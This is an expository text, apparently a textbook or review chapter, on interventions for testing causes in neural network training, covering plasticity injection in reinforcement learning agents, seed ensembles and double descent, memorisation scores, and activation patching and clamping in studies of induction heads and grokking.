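Nikishin and colleagues found some evidence that exploration is not the whole explanation. On one task with rare rewards, an agent without resets learned nothing, even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and so already had useful experience in its buffer. An agent with resets learned the task almost perfectly. In another run, the predicted rewards grew out of control, and resets fixed that too. That case supports the third explanation, since a reset removes runaway predictions as well as old weights.

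Researchers can rule out exploration as a cause by fixing the data in advance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) saved an agent's behaviour at intervals as it learned an Atari game, and used each saved version to generate a set of game states with known future rewards. They then trained one network on these sets in order, and it took longer and longer to fit each new set. A network that started each set with fresh weights did not slow down. The first network's predictions could not influence which data it saw, so the slowdown must have come from the weights it carried over.

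### Plasticity injection

To test for the same problem in an agent that collects its own data, the 2023 study needed to give the network fresh weights without changing its predictions. Write φ(x) for the activity that the body produces for a game state x, and h_θ for the old head with weights θ. Before the intervention, the network predicts

q(x) = h_θ(φ(x))

The researcher freezes θ and draws one set of random weights for a new head. Two copies of this head join the network, one with trainable weights θ₁ and the other with frozen weights θ₂. The prediction becomes

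q(x) = h_θ(φ(x)) + h_θ₁(φ(x)) − h_θ₂(φ(x))

At injection, θ₁ = θ₂, so the last two terms cancel for every input and the network's prediction does not change. If the old head predicts a reward of 5.0 and both copies of the random head output 0.3, the result is 5.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 5.0. During training, the new head learns a correction to the old one. If the trainable copy's output later moves to 1.1 and the body has not changed, the prediction becomes 5.0 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 5.8.

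The cancellation does not stop the new head from learning. Because θ₂ stays fixed, a small change in θ₁ alters the prediction exactly as it would in a freshly initialised head. Setting all the new weights to zero would also preserve the predictions, but it would not work here because the heads in this experiment have two layers, and with both at zero, neither set of weights receives any gradient.

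The body keeps training, and the frozen heads still pass error signals back to it. At first the signals through the two new heads cancel as well, so the body's first update is the same as it would have been without the injection. The number of trainable weights stays the same because the new head replaces an old one of equal size. Injection is therefore a much cleaner intervention than a reset, and the agent's behaviour changes only as the new head learns.

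### Phoenix and Assault

The experiment used Double DQN, a standard agent for Atari games, on 57 games with three seeds each. The agent's network had five layers, and the last two formed the "head". Training ran for 200 million frames, usually with one injection after 50 million, though the researchers also tried injecting after 25 or 100 million. They compared each agent's progress with and without the injection.

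In Phoenix, the ordinary agent's score had stopped rising. Injection doubled its final score, and injecting earlier made the improvement come sooner. Nikishin and colleagues infer that the network had lost its plasticity by about 25 million frames.

The agent's score also stalled in Assault, but injection made no difference. The researchers found that at a score of about 2,800 the game enters a new phase, which requires an action that had been irrelevant until then. The agent had not discovered that it needed this action, so it never collected the experience a fresh head would need to learn from.

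The two learning curves look much alike without the intervention. Injection distinguishes them because it should improve the performance of an agent that has lost plasticity, but not of one that explores poorly. A reset would have been less informative, because the random behaviour it causes might have led the Assault agent to the missing action by chance.

Because plasticity is broadly defined and hard to measure, Nikishin and colleagues call restored plasticity only their "best interpretation" of why the agents improved, though they consider it the most likely one given how carefully they designed the study. They do not identify what causes plasticity loss.

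Alternatively, the network may have been too small. Injection keeps the number of trainable weights constant, but the old head still contributes to the predictions, and the sum of the old and new heads can represent functions that one head of that size cannot. Injection helped less in larger networks, and a network that was larger from the start reached a similar overall score. Nikishin and colleagues regard a small network as one cause of plasticity loss, but these results don't show whether the Phoenix agent had lost an ability to learn or never had enough capacity.

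The study's game-by-game figures somewhat overstate the benefit of injection. Each is the best score among the agents injected after 25, 50 and 100 million frames, and with three seeds those scores are noisy. The comparison of overall scores avoids this problem by fixing the injection at 50 million frames. In that comparison, injection clearly improved on the ordinary agent, while periodic resets and two other remedies did not.

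Preserving the old head's predictions can also be a disadvantage. If they have grown out of control, the new head has to correct them after injection, whereas a reset removes them immediately.

### Tests in other settings

*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) used both interventions on agents that control simulated robots from camera images. It first tested resets with and without data augmentation, which randomly alters the images during training. Resets helped considerably without augmentation, but with it they had little effect or even did some harm. This suggests that augmentation had already prevented most of the plasticity loss that resets repair.

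These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts rewards. Ma and colleagues injected new weights into each separately and concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main obstacle to learning. Resetting the critic would have disrupted its predictions, and through them the actor's training, so injection was better for locating the problem.

Both methods did badly in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024), which tested them on agents that learn only from their current behaviour, without a buffer of old experience. The agents collected jewels in small mazes. Between rounds, in separate versions of the experiment, the researchers shuffled the image's pixels, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old.

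Resetting the final layer did not prevent plasticity loss in any of the three versions. Plasticity injection, applied here only to the final layer, did worse than no intervention. With shuffled pixels or replaced mazes, networks that restarted with entirely fresh weights in each round did better than those that continued from their old weights. Methods that kept all the weights small or close to their starting values also helped.

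The most natural explanation is that much of the problem lay in the body of the network, so a new final layer could not fix it. Shuffled pixels are the clearest example, because the earliest layers have to learn a new arrangement of the image. A network may therefore have lost plasticity in its earlier layers even when injecting a new head has no effect. In Assault, the stronger evidence for an exploration problem came from examining the game and finding the action the agent had failed to learn.

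## Ensembles as a test of whether chance in training causes an effect

Nikishin and colleagues used only three seeds per game, so they could not fully separate the benefit of plasticity injection from luck. Luck can also be the explanation being tested, as in the earlier example of the forgotten photographs. Averaging twenty networks in that example would remove errors due to luck but keep those that every run shares.

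Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's networks is an intervention on the random choices in training. The data, architecture and training procedure stay the same, but the averaged prediction depends much less on any one seed.

### What averaging removes

The effect is easiest to calculate for networks that predict a number, with squared error as the measure. Suppose K networks train on the same data with independent seeds. On a fixed task, the expected error of their average is

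error = noise + bias² + V_data + V_seed / K

Noise is variation in the test answers that no model could predict. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the average prediction over all possible training sets and seeds. V_data is the variance from the choice of training set, after averaging over seeds, and V_seed is the variance between seeds on the same training set. Only V_seed shrinks as the number of networks K grows, because the networks differ only in their seeds.

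In an invented case with no noise, a single network has an error of 0.50, with 0.10 from squared bias, 0.10 from variance due to the training data and 0.30 from variance due to the seed. Averaging ten networks that differ only in seed reduces the error to 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.23. If shared bias were the cause instead, with 0.40 from squared bias, 0.10 from the data and nothing from the seed, the error would stay at 0.50 however many networks were averaged. The test can't separate bias from variance due to the data, since averaging reduces neither.

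Averaging over seeds should do almost nothing for a model that hardly depends on the seed. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) provides a check of this on insurance data. Averaging lowered the test error of transformers by 0.001003, but that of a generalised linear model, a much simpler model, by only 0.000018.

The formula is not exact for classification. If 60% of networks mistake a certain cat for a dog and the rest get it right, a majority vote of them all is wrong, whereas a single network picked at random is right 40% of the time. The result also depends on the score used. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, point out that averaging networks that guess at random lowers their cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, even though the ensemble's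 accuracy is still at chance.

### Double descent

Researchers have used ensembles to investigate double descent, in which test error first falls as networks grow, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which a network is just large enough to fit its training data), and then falls again. Early stopping can prevent this pattern. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

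If the peak comes from differences between seeds, averaging networks trained from different seeds should shrink it. If larger networks improve only because their error depends less on the seed, the ensemble's error should stay flat beyond the threshold.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, tested this on networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The error of single networks peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly. When the predictions of 20 networks were averaged, the error was nearly flat beyond the threshold, so larger networks did better there mainly because their predictions varied less with the starting weights. They argue that, in large networks, the extra error from this variation shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of weights, so four times as many weights would roughly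 halve it.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, ensembles of medium-sized networks reached 80.7% accuracy, while the widest single networks reached only about 77.5%. If width only reduced the effect of the seed, a wide enough network should match the ensemble. The widest networks may still have varied, or medium-sized networks may learn better features. Geiger and colleagues suggest that changes in a network's features during training, which are smaller in wider networks, may play a part.

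*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) instead attributes the second fall to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. As networks grow, these solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training finds them more easily. The ensemble results don't rule this out, because networks that reach flat solutions may also make more similar predictions.

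### Label noise and the seed together

A vanishing peak is not enough to conclude that the starting weights caused it, as *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) shows. The paper analyses a two-layer network trained on labels that contain random errors. The first layer keeps its random starting weights, so only the second layer learns. The calculation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but its predictions closely match simulations.

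They split the test error into four terms: bias, the choice of training inputs, the starting weights, and label noise. With very little regularisation, only the last two have a peak at the threshold. When K networks train on the same data, including the same wrong labels, those two terms become

starting weights: I / K

label noise: A + B / K

Here, I is the starting-weights term for a single network, A is the label-noise error that all the networks share, and B is the part that depends on each network's random first layer. In the simpler formula above, A counts towards V_data and B towards V_seed.

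Averaging reduces the harm from wrong labels even though every network has learned them. At the threshold, each network has just enough adjustable weights to fit every label exactly, and small errors in the labels can become large errors on new inputs. The inputs with large errors depend on each network's random features, so averaging cancels much of the error.

Suppose that label noise causes the whole peak and adds 0.30 to the error of a single network, with A = 0.02 and B = 0.28. Averaging ten networks would reduce this to A + B/10 = 0.048. The peak would almost vanish, but training on clean labels would also remove it.

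A researcher could separate the two causes by building the opposite kind of ensemble, in which every network has the same starting weights but a fresh set of random label errors. In this model, averaging over these networks would remove the label-noise term and leave the starting-weights term.

Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2022), in *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, ran a related comparison on image classifiers. They trained several networks with each of several sets of wrong labels. They then combined the same networks into ensembles whose members shared their wrong labels and ensembles whose members had different ones. Both kinds of ensemble reduced the peak almost equally well.

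They conclude that most of the variation near the peak comes from starting weights and other randomness in training, and only a little from the label noise. But d'Ascoli and colleagues' formula suggests a narrower conclusion. Both kinds of ensemble reduce B, but only the kind with different wrong labels reduces A, so the comparison shows that A is small and reveals little about the size of B. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also found no double descent on CIFAR-10 without label noise. In their networks, the peak seems to require both wrong labels and differences in how each run fits them.

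### How many networks to average

A peak that remains after averaging doesn't prove a shared cause, because the ensemble may be too small. If V_seed is 3.0 instead of 0.30, averaging ten networks only reduces it to 0.30. Geiger and colleagues found that averaging becomes less useful at the threshold, where the networks' outputs vary enormously.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026) measured how many networks this test needs in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised, using 64 seeds, and compared two widths on the rising side of the double descent peak. The wider network's ensemble had the lower error only when they averaged 32 or more networks. When they randomised all the labels, the loss still rose with width after averaging 16 networks, the most they tried. If they had stopped at ten networks, either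 result could have looked like evidence of a cause shared by all the networks rather than chance in training.

One can estimate the error of an infinitely large ensemble by plotting the error against 1/K and extending the line to 1/K = 0. The formula predicts a straight line for squared error, and Geiger and colleagues found the same relationship for classification error on digits.

Cheng and Spiegel's main comparison is more striking but harder to interpret. With fully random labels, the best possible strategy is to give all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of 2.303. At one width near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, while an ensemble had 2.303. But they trained that ensemble with a different method, which adds random noise to each update and favours small weights, so the lower loss can't be attributed to averaging alone.

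### Random errors or different features

When averaging helps, the seed must have affected the predictions, but this could happen in more than one way. The networks might all learn much the same thing, each with its own random errors. Or each might learn different patterns in the data, so that the ensemble combines what they learned.

Allen-Zhu and Li favour the second explanation and illustrate it with an example. A car is recognisable by its wheels or by its headlights. Suppose 80% of car pictures show both, 10% show only the wheels and 10% show only the headlights, and that the other class also has two such features. Depending on its starting weights, a network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Those images then produce almost no gradient. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorises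 those images instead. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones. An ensemble of several networks will almost certainly cover all the features and classify nearly all images correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer network.

The variance formula can't distinguish these explanations. A network that learned only wheels fails on cars without visible wheels, one that learned only headlights fails on cars without visible headlights, and both failures count towards V_seed.

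Distillation, which trains a network to match another model's outputs, offers some evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li distilled an ensemble of ten image classifiers into single networks of the original size, using ten seeds. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Model | One network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the labels | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Trained to match the first ensemble | 78.9% | 80.4% |

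Averaging added almost 5 points for the original networks but only 1.4 for the distilled ones. This fits the different-features account, since a distilled network would already have most of the features. But the ensemble's outputs may also be less noisy targets than the labels, in which case the distilled networks would simply make fewer random errors. (Mixing data from several teachers likewise dilutes whatever is peculiar to one of them.)

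Another experiment used an intermediate layer of a trained network as the input to new networks. In one case, restricting the new networks to an eighth of that layer's channels lowered the accuracy of single networks from 78.5% to 74.9%, but lowered ensemble accuracy only from 81.8% to 81.7%. The data therefore allow several ways to recognise the same object. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary networks, which receive all the channels, learn different ways from one another.

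A more direct test would add two artificial marks to each class of image, with 80% of images showing both marks, 10% showing only the first, and 10% only the second. After training many networks, the researcher would erase one mark at a time from test images to see which marks each network relies on, then compare ensembles whose members all rely on the same marks with mixed ensembles of equally accurate members. If ensembles improve accuracy by combining different features, the same-mark ensembles should stay near 90% and the mixed ones should approach 100%. If they improve it only because their members make different random errors, both kinds should improve by about the same amount.

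### One larger network

An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many parameters as one member, so the natural control is a single larger network with the same total number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li added up the outputs of ten networks and trained the sum as one model. It reached 73.2% on CIFAR-100, worse than a single small network, so size alone doesn't explain the 81.1% reached by an ensemble of separately trained networks. In models with fixed random features, however, training the sum did better than averaging separately trained models. Ensemble gains in such models, including d'Ascoli and colleagues', may therefore have a different source from gains in networks that learn their features.

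Rath-Manakidis and colleagues made the comparison at 10% label noise. Six networks with 11.1 million parameters in total had an error of 9.2%, against 13.1% for one network with 11.2 million. Even six networks with 1.6 million parameters in total had an error of 11.6%.

An ensemble doesn't always outperform a single network with the same total number of parameters. Deng and Shi (2021), in *Ensembling With a Fixed Parameter Budget*, explain this as a balance between two effects. Averaging reduces variance, but splitting the parameters makes each member smaller and can increase its bias. On CIFAR-10, two small ResNets outperformed one large one at every size after 200 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes the advantage was smaller, and at small sizes it disappeared. Their theoretical model also predicts that stronger regularisation reduces the advantage.

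When an ensemble beats a single network with the same total number of parameters, extra parameters can't explain the improvement. If the ensemble does worse, the result is less informative, because the seed may still cause much of the error in each small network while the bias added by using smaller networks outweighs the error that averaging removes.

Some researchers have looked for missing features by testing networks on unfamiliar data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks did much better on unfamiliar data than one larger network, although they performed similarly on familiar data. It concludes that the single network had missed useful features. But the evidence is mixed. The same work cites an argument by Abe and colleagues that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar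 data mostly follows from its performance on familiar data, and Rath-Manakidis and colleagues found a close linear relationship between the two.

### Ensembles of language models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles with larger networks when data are scarce. They trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and estimated how low the loss could go. For a single model with carefully tuned regularisation, the estimated limit was 3.43, however many parameters it had. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, it was 3.34, and an ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43. The estimated limits varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, so the difference is probably real.

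They also varied the sources of chance separately. Changing only the starting weights gave most of the benefit, and so did changing only the order of the training data. Neither source is therefore necessary for most of the gain, which an experiment that varied both at once could not have shown. Different starting weights in an ensemble are not enough reason to credit its gain to initialisation.

A single 300-million-parameter model trained to match an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The original models were therefore large enough to perform better, but ordinary training had not produced that performance.

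*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable loss into the part that ensemble averaging recovers and the part that remains, and examines how each changes with model size. Both shrink as models grow, but the recoverable part shrinks more slowly. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters would cut the recoverable part by about 31% and the remaining part by about 42%. Chance would then account for a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models.

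These figures are less certain than the measured losses. The split depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, and many of the ensembles are only pairs, so the study extrapolates to larger ones. Some pairs differ in training data or method as well as seed.

### Randomly assigning training examples

Many training runs can also reveal the effect of a single training example. The direct method is to train with and without the example, using enough seeds to average out chance, but doing this for each of 50,000 examples could take millions of runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed far fewer runs because they trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

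Every example is present in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest. For a training image i, the memorisation score is

P(correct on i | i included) − P(correct on i | i left out)

If networks classify an unusual bee image correctly in 95% of the runs that include it in training and 15% of the runs that leave it out, its score is the difference, 0.80. The same difference in accuracy on a test image measures the bee image's influence on that test image. Chance decides which runs include the bee image, so the two groups of runs have no other systematic difference. The same runs can be used to score every example.

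On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly influenced a test image of the same class. They then trained 100 new networks without the training images in those pairs. Accuracy on the linked test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The new runs matter because some of the pairs might have been selected by chance.

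Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one body on all the data, then trained only new output heads on the random subsets. They found 38 memorised examples this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They take this as evidence that most memorisation happens in the body. The shortcut also fails as an intervention, because it leaves an example out of the head's training data after the body has learned from it.

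### Why the run is the unit of replication

The guaranteed precision of Feldman and Zhang's estimates depends on the number of training runs. With 4,000 runs, the typical error in a score is at most about 0.035. Showing the same image to the same networks again would not reduce this error.

The same principle applies to any claim about what a training procedure does. A network tested on 10,000 images gives 10,000 answers, but they all come from one set of weights and one seed. If R runs each face n new test images, the variance of their average accuracy is

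σ²_run / R + σ²_image / (R · n)

where σ_run is the spread between runs and σ_image is the spread between answers to individual images. Suppose these are 3 and 50 percentage points. One run tested on 10,000 images has a standard error of 3.04 points, and testing it on a million images would only reduce this to 3.00. Ten runs tested on 1,000 images each have a standard error of 1.07 points, for the same total number of answers as the first design.

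Testing on more inputs is enough if the claim is about one trained network, but a claim about training needs more training runs. Han and colleagues' results varied so much across six seeds that a single run could have made their change to training look almost useless or very effective.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports every run separately. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text altered to strengthen or weaken evidence that a phrasing is unacceptable. Across five seeds, the measured effect ranged from +0.66 to +0.84 when the evidence was stronger, from −0.49 to −0.38 when it was weaker, and from −0.02 to +0.06 in the control. The ranges don't overlap, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the result.

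All five runs started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so they replicate the fine-tuning but not the original training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models which share more of their training before branching apart disagree less with each other. An ensemble of fine-tuned copies can therefore average out the effects of chance in fine-tuning, but not any from before the branch, which all the copies share.

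## Changing activity during training and afterwards

Freezing, rewinding and reinitialising all act on a network's weights. Researchers can instead overwrite the activity those weights produce, either by ablation or patching in a finished network or saved checkpoint, or by clamping throughout training.

### Ablation, patching and clamping

A common test sentence for language models is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". A positive value means the model rates "Mary" as the more likely of the two.

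To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on the sentence, replaces the component's output with an uninformative value and lets the later layers compute as usual. The effect of the ablation is the resulting fall in the logit difference. The new value can be zero, the component's average output over many sentences, or its output on an unrelated sentence. Outputs from unrelated sentences are realistic, but the result depends on which sentence is used, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged the results over 15 of them.

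Patching needs a source sentence that differs from the original in one respect, such as "Alice" in place of the second "John". The researcher runs the model on the source sentence and saves the component's activity. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, overwrites the component's activity with the saved version and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the component's activity at that point affects the answer.

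Clamping overwrites activity at every training step while weights elsewhere in the network continue to train. Researchers often use the clamp to supply a perfect version of one part of a computation, so they can see how the network learns the other parts.

Changing a component's activity can be far more selective than changing its weights. A researcher can overwrite the activity only at the second "John", or block its influence on one later computation while preserving its influence on another. Patching can also insert particular content to test whether the answer changes to match.

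### Attention heads and induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares a query, computed from the activity there, with a key from each position up to and including that one. Positions whose keys match the query better get more attention. The head then weights a value from each position by the attention it gets and adds the sum to the shared stream of activity.

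An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given "A 0 B 1 A", it predicts 0. The mechanism takes two layers. A previous-token head in the lower layer copies each token one position forward, so the position of 0 also carries a record of A. At the final A, the induction head in the upper layer attends to the position with that record and copies the 0 there to the output. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads may explain much of language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

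Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each on a task that calls for this mechanism. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The researchers drew the labels at random for every input, so the network could not succeed by memorising them.

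For a long time, the network was only 50% accurate because it had learned to pick one of the two labels shown, but not which one was correct. Then its loss dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 99.99%. Induction heads formed at the same time, and all eight heads in the second layer came to behave at least somewhat like induction heads.

### Removing one head, or all but one

Singh and colleagues ablated second-layer heads one at a time in the trained network. The largest loss in accuracy, about 1%, came from removing Head 3, the strongest induction head. When they instead ablated every second-layer head except one, Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, and some of the other heads also did well alone.

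Head 3 is almost sufficient for the task but not necessary, because the other seven heads together can make up for its loss. A researcher who saw only the single ablations might have concluded that none of these heads mattered much.

The researchers also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full network. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning without being necessary for it. Head 3 learned fastest alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. But Head 1, which became the second strongest, was among the slowest alone, so a head's learning speed alone only roughly predicts its role in the full network.

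Heads in the first layer could affect the second layer by influencing where its heads attend or what those heads copy. To find out which, Singh and colleagues ran the intact network and saved the second layer's attention patterns. They then ran it again with some first-layer heads ablated and the saved patterns restored. In another version, they restored the second layer's values instead.

| Ablated first-layer heads | Accuracy with attention patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
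|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter because they affect where the second layer attends, and the other five heads matter because they affect what it copies. Resetting the heads' weights would have disrupted both effects at once.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

A sudden drop in loss can occur when several parts are useless until the others work. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that learns three vectors and multiplies them together. With single numbers instead of vectors, the model has to learn a, b and c so that abc = 1, and its loss is

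L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01 at first, so learning is very slow until they have all grown, and then speeds up sharply. Clamping b and c at 1 changes the rate to 1 − a, which is 0.9 at the start, so the loss falls smoothly from the first step. A smooth loss curve therefore suggests that only one part is left to learn, while a plateau followed by a sudden drop suggests that several parts still depend on each other.

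The researchers applied this idea to a network with only Head 3 active in its second layer. They supplied perfect versions of different steps from the start of training.

| Clamped steps | Still to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attending to the previous token | All the other steps | Much the same |
| Attending to the previous token and copying it forward | Matching, and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
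| Everything needed to find the right label | Copying the label to the output | Smooth fall |
| Copying the label to the output | Finding the right label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Copying the label, and both previous-token steps | Matching in the second layer | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden change comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits: the previous-token mechanism in the first layer, query-key matching in the second, and copying the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on how the network finds the match and often assumed that copying was easy.

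The three subcircuits also help explain why the timing of the sudden drop depends on the training data. Adding more kinds of character or more labels delayed the drop. When the researchers isolated each subcircuit by clamping the other two, more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. When they clamped only the first layer, both changes slowed learning, and the reason for each delay was much less clear.

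Fixing weights would have been a poor substitute for these clamps. Singh and colleagues tried giving the first layer the weights of a network that had already learned the task. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a run with the same seed than when they came from a run with a different seed. Networks with different seeds can carry the same information in different directions of activity, and the second layer has to learn which directions carry it. The result therefore depended on which network supplied the weights, as well as on what the first layer computed.

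Activity clamps can have side effects too. To supply the previous-token mechanism, the researchers gave the second layer one set of activity for matching and another for copying. These overlap in an ordinary network, so separating them also made the remaining task a little easier. When the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

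Intervening on a series of checkpoints does not give researchers the same evidence as intervening during training. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave Head 3 perfect attention in each, and measured the loss. By this measure, copying also seemed to develop suddenly, although it develops smoothly when the network learns nothing else. Each measurement involved an intervention, but the checkpoints still came from ordinary training, in which the parts of the network had slowed each other's development.

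### Delaying grokking

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking by altering activity throughout training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. A small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13, fitted its training examples within about 500 steps but took 14,360 on average to generalise.

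They suspected that the network generalises when its final representation becomes concentrated in fewer directions. They measured this with spectral entropy,

H = −(Σₖ pₖ log pₖ) / log d

where d is the number of dimensions and pₖ is the share of the variance along the kth principal component. H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all the dimensions and 0 if it all lies along one. In all ten seeds, H fell sharply before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps.

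H averaged 0.609 when the networks generalised, the value that an even spread over about 19 of 128 dimensions would give. The paper treats this value as a threshold that every run crosses before generalising. But in at least one run H was still 0.654 when the network generalised, so crossing 0.609 can't be a strict requirement.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues replaced each example's representation z at every training step with

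0.9z + 0.1z′

where z′ belongs to another example in the batch. They report that this kept entropy from falling as it normally does. All ten networks still generalised, but 5,020 steps later on average. The evidence for this delay is fairly weak, with p = 0.044 on a one-sided test.

Mixing might have caused the delay by changing the weight norm (the overall size of the weights), which other researchers have linked to grokking. Truong and colleagues therefore ran 30 more seeds with mixing, and kept rescaling the weights to match the norm in ordinary training. The 28 runs that generalised within 50,000 steps did so 8,304 steps later than normal (p = 0.00005).

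A change in norm therefore doesn't explain the delay, but entropy may not explain it either. If z′ comes from an effectively random example, mixing multiplies the variance along every principal component by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so the shares pₖ and the entropy H stay the same. Mixing must then have affected entropy indirectly, by changing what the network learned. It also combined each example with another that usually had a different answer, which could have slowed learning and so delayed both the fall in entropy and generalisation. Mixing only examples with the same answer would be a useful control.

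Truong and colleagues call the fall in entropy necessary but not sufficient. They have good evidence that it isn't sufficient. In a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 on a similar task, yet accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The evidence that it is necessary is much weaker, because all ten networks in the first mixing experiment generalised. Either their entropy stayed high, in which case the fall was not necessary, or it fell later, in which case the experiment did not test what happens without a fall.

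Earlier versions of the paper described the evidence as "causal", but a later version changed this to "interventional". The paper explains that mixing may also have altered the flow of error signals, the optimiser's running estimates or the behaviour of the attention layer, and that these possibilities had not been ruled out. It argues that a fully causal claim would need randomly assigned changes in entropy, with those other quantities controlled. The change of wording is justified, since Woodward's conditions exclude an intervention that can reach the effect by routes other than the proposed cause.

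### Copying heads and suppressing heads

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used ablation and patching to explain a temporary failure in the Pythia language models. Early in training, these models start to prefer the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in choosing between the two names falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 before rising to nearly 100%. Throughout this period, the model gets better at predicting text in general.

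The first patch replaced the activity at the second "John" with activity from a sentence that had a new name there. At step 2,000, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to 0.200, so the model tended to prefer Mary. In the finished model, the same patch lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333. The original activity had therefore harmed the answer early in training but become essential to it by the end. Random activity of the same overall size had almost the same effect as the patch, giving 0.167 at step 2,000 and −0.336 in the finished model. The changes therefore came from disrupting the original activity and had little to do with the new name.

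To find heads that caused the early preference, Dahiya and Blondin ablated every head separately and kept those whose removal helped. They ranked these heads on a separate set of prompts and did not change the list afterwards. For the main test, they used new names and sentences and replaced each head's output with its average over sentences without a repeated name. The output from a single sentence could have changed the answer by introducing another name. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.285 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.381 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

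This shows that the heads were harmful, but not that they copied names. Dahiya and Blondin therefore patched only the values that these heads read at the first "John", replacing them with the values for the other name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score of the original name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257, so the heads' output follows the name they read.

The finished model avoids the error partly through a head that attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At step 2,000, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to that word, compared with 93% in the finished model. Copying the finished head's weights into the early model raised the logit difference by 1.602, about 35% of the way to its final value. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy below 50%, so the problem wasn't just that its output was too weak.

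Patching in the finished head's activity instead of its weights raised the logit difference by only 0.583. The patch tests whether an output computed by the finished model helps the early model, while copying the weights tests whether the head's learned computation helps when it runs on the early model's own activity.

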